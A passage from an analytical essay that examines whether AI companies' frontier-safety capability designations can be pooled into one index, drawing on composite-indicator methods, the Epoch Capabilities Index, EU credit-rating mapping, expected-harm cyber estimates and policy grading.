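| 1, 2 and 10 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 | Q |

The ranking reverses even though each company's tiers are the same in both rows. The policies give no basis for choosing between the two sets of points. Someone who sees the top tier as a catastrophic new kind of threat might prefer the second set, while someone who sees the tiers as steady progress might prefer the first.

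Some rankings are the same whatever points we assign to the tiers, as long as higher tiers get more points. Listed from highest to lowest, Q's tiers are 3, 1, 1 and P's are 2, 2, 2. Q is higher in the first position and lower in the other two, so which company ranks first depends on the points. If Q had 3, 2, 2 instead, it would be higher in the first position and equal in the others, so it would always rank first. A ranking like this requires one company to be at least as high in every position, and it assumes that a tier means the same thing in every domain.

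The points also control the apparent speed of progress. At the end of August 2026, OpenAI was High in both biology and cyber attack. With one point for High, its total was two. Astra's Critical designation raised the cyber score, so that:

with two points for Critical: 2 → 3, a rise of 50%

with ten points for Critical: 2 → 11, a rise of 450%

The second version makes September 2026 look like an explosion and the first like an ordinary month.

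Averages have the same problem as totals. A statement such as "the average tier rose by half a step" assumes that all steps are equal. A median avoids this assumption, but with two or three domains per company it discards most of the information.

### Conditions for combining measures

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008, sets out ten steps for combining unlike measures into one indicator. The builder should first define clearly what the indicator is meant to measure, then choose data that fit that definition and explain how to treat missing values. After putting the data on a common scale, the builder should justify the weights and the method of combining the data, then test how much the results change under other reasonable choices.

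Anyone building a designation index first has to define "frontier progress", which could mean the best model anywhere, the average of the leading companies or the danger to the public. An index of the best model would use the highest designation, while a measure of danger would have to include safeguards, since a Critical model behind strong access controls may be less dangerous than a High model that anyone can use without restrictions.

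Adding scores also allows a strength in one domain to make up for a weakness in another, which the handbook calls compensability. A company at Critical for cyber attack and nothing in biology gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, the same total as a company at High in both (1 + 1 = 2). The first company's model may be able to break into well-defended systems, while the second's may help novices with known weapons, and somebody planning a government's response would want to know which.

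Multiplying scores instead, as some composite indicators do, can reduce compensability, but it makes this index worse. The first company's score becomes 2 × 0 = 0, so a missing biology designation cancels out the highest cyber tier in the record. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so the builder would have to give it a zero or invent a factor.

Robustness tests are the easiest step to carry out, and the index does badly on them. Across the counting rules above, Anthropic's total ranges from 0 to 12 and the trend changes direction. Country rankings often shift by a few places when researchers change the weights, and they can still separate the top from the bottom. But this index covers only three companies, and one of them moves from last place to a tie for first.

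### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links models

The Epoch Capabilities Index also reduces many unlike results to one number, and it avoids the worst of these problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, doesn't assign points to benchmarks by hand. It estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time, from all the scores together. In its basic form,

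expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A much stronger model should score nearly 100%.

The method can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as others connect them. Suppose that *a* is 1 and that there are three models and two tests:

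| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | Not taken |
| Model Z | 73% | 50% |
| Model Y | Not taken | 73% |

On Test 1, a score of 73% puts Z one unit above X. On Test 2, the same score puts Y one unit above Z. Y is therefore two units above X, although X and Y have no test in common. Without Z, we couldn't compare them, because each has only one score and Test 2 could be far harder or far easier than Test 1.

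With hundreds of scores, many such chains connect each pair of models, so an error in one test has less influence. The index still depends on the choice of benchmarks, and a company can inflate its position by training heavily for a particular test. The units are arbitrary, but differences between scores have a consistent meaning within the statistical model, unlike differences between tiers. The index measures general capability and does not estimate how much a model helps with weapons.

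Designations have no equivalent of model Z. OpenAI assesses its own models against High and Critical, Anthropic assesses its own against CB-1 and CB-2, and no model has received a finding under two companies' policies. If OpenAI's thresholds and all its models were ten units higher than they seem, both companies' designations would stay the same. We therefore can't use the designations to determine whether OpenAI's scale should be shifted relative to Anthropic's.

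Outside testers provide some overlap. The UK AI Security Institute has tested both Astra and the model behind Mythos 5.2, but it doesn't decide whether either one crosses a company's threshold. Linking the two companies' thresholds would require something like Anthropic judging Astra against CB-1 and OpenAI judging Mythos 5.2 against High, each with its usual tests and standard of proof. If both companies judged that a model crossed their thresholds, outsiders still wouldn't know which threshold was higher. They would learn that only from a model that crossed one threshold but not the other, and they would need many such models to estimate the distance between the two.

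## Comparisons between companies that hold

The best case for combining the designations comes from biological risk in 2025. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe nearly the same danger, and the two companies first took precautions at those thresholds 56 days apart. Google reported a weapons alert that August. Three companies became worried at about the same time, which is some evidence that AI had begun to matter for biological weapons. A coarse signal may also be better than none, since most people can't test the models themselves.

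Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) pooled the three announcements in *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers from 30 countries. They reported that three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models might help people create biological weapons. This use of the announcements is sound even though Google's alert and OpenAI's High label follow different rules, because it counts companies that were uncertain and took precautions.

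A pooled index has to claim more, namely that the labels agree because the models had reached similar levels of capability.

### How independent the agreement is

If each company had picked a random day within the same two years, the chance of the two dates falling within 56 days of each other would be

1 − (1 − 56 ÷ 730)² ≈ 15%

That is too high to rule out coincidence. If the dates are connected, the cause may include the ideas, advisers and tests that the companies share, as well as capability.

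The companies' thresholds are alike partly because the companies started from the same proposals. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies. OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that its approach draws on METR's proposal. OpenAI also takes feedback from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and Google.

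OpenAI and Anthropic also use some of the same biology tests. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 was close to the maximum score on the long written questions about biological threats in May 2025, and GPT-5 had reached the maximum by August. When models score at or near the maximum on a shared test, companies can adopt precautions at around the same time even if their models differ in other ways.

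How much a second company's announcement adds depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that the best models give novices real help with weapons, and that a company is twice as likely to take precautions if they do than if they don't. After one company's announcement, the chance rises to 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. A second, fully independent announcement would raise it to 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. If the second company only repeated the first one's reasoning, the chance would stay at 67%.

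The truth is probably somewhere in between, because each company also had evidence of its own, such as Anthropic's planning trial with Opus 4.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which both companies use, is more informative than the labels. Anterola and colleagues give these approximate scores:

| Model | Release | Virology score | Lower weapons threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 30% | Below High |
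| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35% | Precautionary designation |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 41% | Precautionary designation |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% | Still treated as High |

GPT-5 scored 11 points more than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.5 scored 11 points more than GPT-5. An index of designations rises with the first gain but not the second. A finer signal exists in the same domain and covers both companies, which weakens the argument that a coarse signal is better than none.

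The companies' designations nearly coincided in biology but in no other domain, and one such case is not enough to calibrate a scale. For cyberattacks, Google's first alert and OpenAI's first High label came in different years, and Anthropic has no threshold.

Adding more companies would make matters worse. In Microsoft's policy, as quoted by METR, one way a model can reach the "critical" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is by significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. That is much closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical, so a timeline that matched levels by name would put Microsoft one level ahead of OpenAI for a similar finding.

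### Credit ratings as a test case

Financial regulators have a similar problem. Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and each agency has its own scale and methods. Banks in the European Union use these grades to work out how much capital they must hold, so regulators need to know which grades are equivalent.

Their solution is to map every agency's grades to six "credit quality steps". EU law gives this task to a joint committee of financial supervisors, according to the European Banking Authority's *Revised Draft ITS on the Mapping of ECAIs’ Credit Assessments* (2023). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/1799* (2016) contains the method.

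Supervisors take all the companies that had a given grade on a certain date and count how many defaulted within three years. They then compare the long-run default rate with a fixed range for each step, which the table *Long-run benchmark* provides:

| Credit quality step | Share of companies that default within three years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.17% to 0.54% |
| 3 | 0.55% to 2.39% |
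| 4 | 2.40% to 10.99% |
| 5 | 11.00% to 26.49% |
| 6 | 26.50% or more |

For example, two agencies might each have a grade called "A". The first gives it to 1,000 companies, of which 5 default and 40 have their ratings withdrawn without defaulting. A withdrawn rating counts as half a company, so the default rate is

5 ÷ (960 + 20) ≈ 0.51%

The second agency gives its "A" to 800 companies, of which 12 (1.5%) default. If these rates hold over the long run, the supervisors can put the first agency's "A" in step 2 and the second agency's in step 3 without deciding whose definition of "A" sounds stricter.

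The European Commission also made the default rates comparable by applying the same three-year period and the same definition of default, which includes bankruptcy and missed payments, to every agency. The long-run rate is an average over at least 20 half-yearly groups of companies and has to include a recession. Supervisors also check whether the short-run default rate for a grade stays above a warning level for two years in a row. If it does, the agency may have relaxed its standards, and the grade may need to move to a worse step. A similar check would be useful for AI policies, because companies often rewrite their thresholds without renaming them.

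There is no comparable outcome for capability tiers. The nearest equivalent to a default would be a catastrophe that somebody caused with a model in a given tier. No such biological attack has happened, and we would hardly want to wait for enough of them to calculate a rate. Suppose that each model in one tier has a 3% chance of contributing to a catastrophe within three years, and that each model in another tier has a 6% chance. With ten models in each, the chance of seeing no catastrophe at all is

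0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% for the safer tier

0.94¹⁰ ≈ 54% for the more dangerous tier

We could therefore learn very little from a clean record about which tier was which. The record is also too short, since the three-year period for Claude Opus 4, whose designation is the earliest in the dated list, doesn't end until May 2028.

Cyber attacks are common enough to count, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attack would have succeeded without one. Safeguards also affect the count, because a company that designates a model adds protections, and if they work, the model causes less harm. A tier of very dangerous models with excellent safeguards could therefore cause less harm than a tier of milder models with poor ones.

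When a grade has few defaults, the European rules let supervisors fall back on estimates from the agency, the written meaning of the grade and its position on the agency's scale. Comparing the wording of High and CB-1 is similar to using a grade's written meaning. But the Commission considers the meaning and position of a grade especially helpful when supervisors already know where the neighbouring grades belong. None of the AI companies' tiers has a known position on a common scale, so there is no neighbouring tier to compare against.

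Scarce data also makes the mapping more political. The supervisors wanted to treat agencies with few ratings more cautiously after three years. The Commission overruled them because three large agencies had about 90% of the market, and it didn't want to make entry harder for small ones. Every part of a mapping of AI tiers would depend on judgements like this.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues propose estimating the harm instead of waiting to observe it. As in their biological model, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success for each type of attack. They add up the results with and without AI, and the difference is the harm AI adds. In principle, this puts thresholds that describe abilities, such as OpenAI's High threshold for cyber attacks, in the same unit as Google's threshold, which describes expected harm.

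Their cyber model covers ten types of attack. In the one for phishing and stolen accounts, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and losses of $10,000 per success:

80 million × 0.10 × $10,000 = $80 billion

They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these succeed:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

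Across all ten types, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year. The estimate also adjusts for how a company releases the model. Publishing the model's weights is assumed to double the harm to $135.8 billion, and restricting the model to trusted users is assumed to cut it to $0.32 billion. This adjustment addresses a weakness of capability tiers, since two models with the same label may be available to very different people.

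But the total doesn't separate models well. The authors estimate about $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, $55.9 billion for one like GPT-5.5 and $67.9 billion for one like Mythos Preview. About 73% of the Mythos figure comes from simple, high-volume crimes such as phishing and fraudulent business emails. On an index of expected harm, a model that can't finish the attack would therefore score almost three-quarters as high as one that usually can.

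The paper acknowledges how uncertain these numbers are. Its figures for the ten types of attack were chosen to add up to the $500 billion estimate of global cybercrime, which is itself very uncertain. Its adjustments for different kinds of release are unsourced assumptions. The estimates also leave out the benefits to defenders. If AI-assisted defence cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the simple crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

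The simulated network gives an estimated 60% chance that an advanced attack on a company succeeds, while multiplying the chances at each stage gives 8.4%. The $67.9 billion total is based on the 60% estimate. With 8.4%, it would be about $52 billion.

The paper makes only one strong claim from its model, that public access to such a system adds more than $1 billion of harm a year. The claim holds across the whole range of cybercrime estimates. But the comparison with the $1 billion figure in California's law is loose, because the law refers to a single incident and the model adds up a year of mostly small ones.

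### The proposed cyber trigger

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their common cyber threshold on how often a model completes the whole simulated attack, not on dollars. They propose that a company should strengthen its safeguards when that rate is distinguishable from zero. Every model uses the same surrounding software, and each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

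The budget must be fixed because a company could otherwise keep a model below the threshold by testing it with a smaller one. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, models completed up to 59% more of the attack, with no sign of levelling off.

With a yes-or-no trigger, nobody has to defend a particular percentage. No model released before 2026 completed the attack, so the first completions marked a real change. GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs and Mythos Preview six of ten, so both companies would have had to act in April 2026.

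The statistical rule needs work, however. It is meant to keep the result from depending on one lucky run, by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval it uses, one success is always enough. For one completion in ten runs, the lower end of a 95% interval is about 0.25%.

The number of runs therefore matters a great deal. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has this chance of triggering the rule:

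with 10 runs: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

with 50 runs: 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The proposed rule would require companies to fix the number of runs in advance, but it doesn't specify a number, and all companies would need to use the same one. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed 5% would protect better against luck, but the choice of 5% would need to be justified. Mythos Preview's six completions would have met this stricter rule, but GPT-5.5's two would not.

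The trigger also can't rank models that have passed it. The paper suggests higher steps for finding and exploiting real software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets without help. An index of progress would need these steps because models had already passed the simple trigger by April 2026.

The table shows what each part of the proposal would make comparable.

| Part of the proposal | What it would make comparable | What would remain a problem |
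|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Thresholds that describe abilities and thresholds that describe damage | Most of the inputs are assumptions |
| Adjustment for type of release | One model with different kinds of access | Nobody has measured how well the access controls work |
| Completion of the simulated attack | Models from different companies on one cyber test | The result is only yes or no, and depends on the number of runs |
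| AI progress at five times the normal rate for three months | The speed of progress at each company | The cause of the speed-up may be unclear |
| Biological threshold | Nothing yet | There is no suitable shared test |

### One outside tester

A shared test is most convincing when one outside body runs it. The best example so far is the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, and its results do not match the designations.

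In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model designated High for cyber attack. In the results that Anterola and colleagues collected, it completed about 11 of the 32 steps on average, as did Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 16. Anthropic therefore had the stronger model on this test, although a timeline of designations would show OpenAI pulling ahead that month.

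Even on a shared test, differences in set-up can change results a lot. CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, had a top success rate of about 20% in its public version. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 with its own set-up and only some of the tasks. Putting the two figures in one table would be as misleading as combining designations. Results for the same model can also vary. The institute first reported three full completions in ten runs for Mythos Preview and later reported six.

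Outside testing also depends on the access each company gives. If one company provides a model before release with its safeguards switched off and another provides only the public version, the tester may be measuring the first model's capability and the second model's safeguards. Ideally, the tester would choose the version, budget and number of runs, and publish them with every result.

### Legal definitions

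Laws could also make the companies' frameworks more alike. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in mind, and the framework's definition of harm is close to California's. If every company used that definition, their statements about risk would at least refer to the same size of disaster.

Developers that share a definition of harm can still use different tiers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, but each developer writes its own. OpenAI's legal tiers, for example, reuse wording it wrote for much larger disasters. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), which gives companies a reason to follow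 their frameworks but also to commit to less in them.

The EU code is more specific about tiers. According to METR, companies that sign it must define tiers by capability, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI believes that Astra already meets the wording of its highest cyber tier, so the company seems to need a new one to meet the last requirement. But each company writes its own tiers, so two companies could meet that requirement with very different ones.

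The law may also reduce the number of domains that only one company covers. OpenAI's legal framework includes manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category in its Preparedness Framework. The legal framework has three tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI still describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

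### Grades for the policies

Several groups grade the companies' safety policies. Each group's grades can be compared across companies, unlike the designations, because the group applies the same criteria to every company. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 54%.

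These grades compare written commitments. They don't measure whether a company keeps those commitments or how capable its models are. The scoring involves judgement, although the researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores so that others could check them. Each grade applies only to the version of the policy that the researchers read.

The grades help explain why designations are hard to compare. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Bengio and colleagues found that companies often don't connect a capability to its likely real-world effects. Without that link, nobody can tell whether two companies' tiers represent the same amount of danger.

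### Which comparisons are sound

The safest comparison is between two models from the same company, in the same domain and under the same version of its policy. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Cyber at High and GPT-6 Cyber at Critical under one set of definitions. If it required the same standard of proof for both labels, it is reasonable to conclude that OpenAI considers the newer model more capable of cyber attack.

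Comparisons between companies should use results from the shared test instead of the companies' labels. "Claude Opus 4.6 completed more steps than GPT-5.3-Codex with the same budget" is a meaningful comparison, but "OpenAI reached High and Anthropic did not" isn't. The table applies this distinction to the main kinds of comparison.

| Comparison | Sound? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Same company, domain and policy version | Yes, for the order of the tiers | The company used the same standard of proof; the size of the step remains unknown |
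| Same company and domain, different policy versions | Only with an overlap | The company assessed the same models under both versions |
| Same domain, different companies, shared test | Yes, for the test scores | Same tasks, budget, software and number of runs; similar access to each model |
| Same domain, different companies, labels only | Only as a count of companies that took precautions | Each company has a threshold in the domain; precautionary designations and alerts are marked as such |
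| Speed of AI progress at different companies | Yes, if measured in the same way | Same benchmarks, baseline period and minimum length of time |
| Different companies' written policies | Yes, for their commitments | Same criteria; the comparison names the version of each policy |
| All others, including totals across domains and a single timeline for all companies | No | No available correction makes the labels equivalent |
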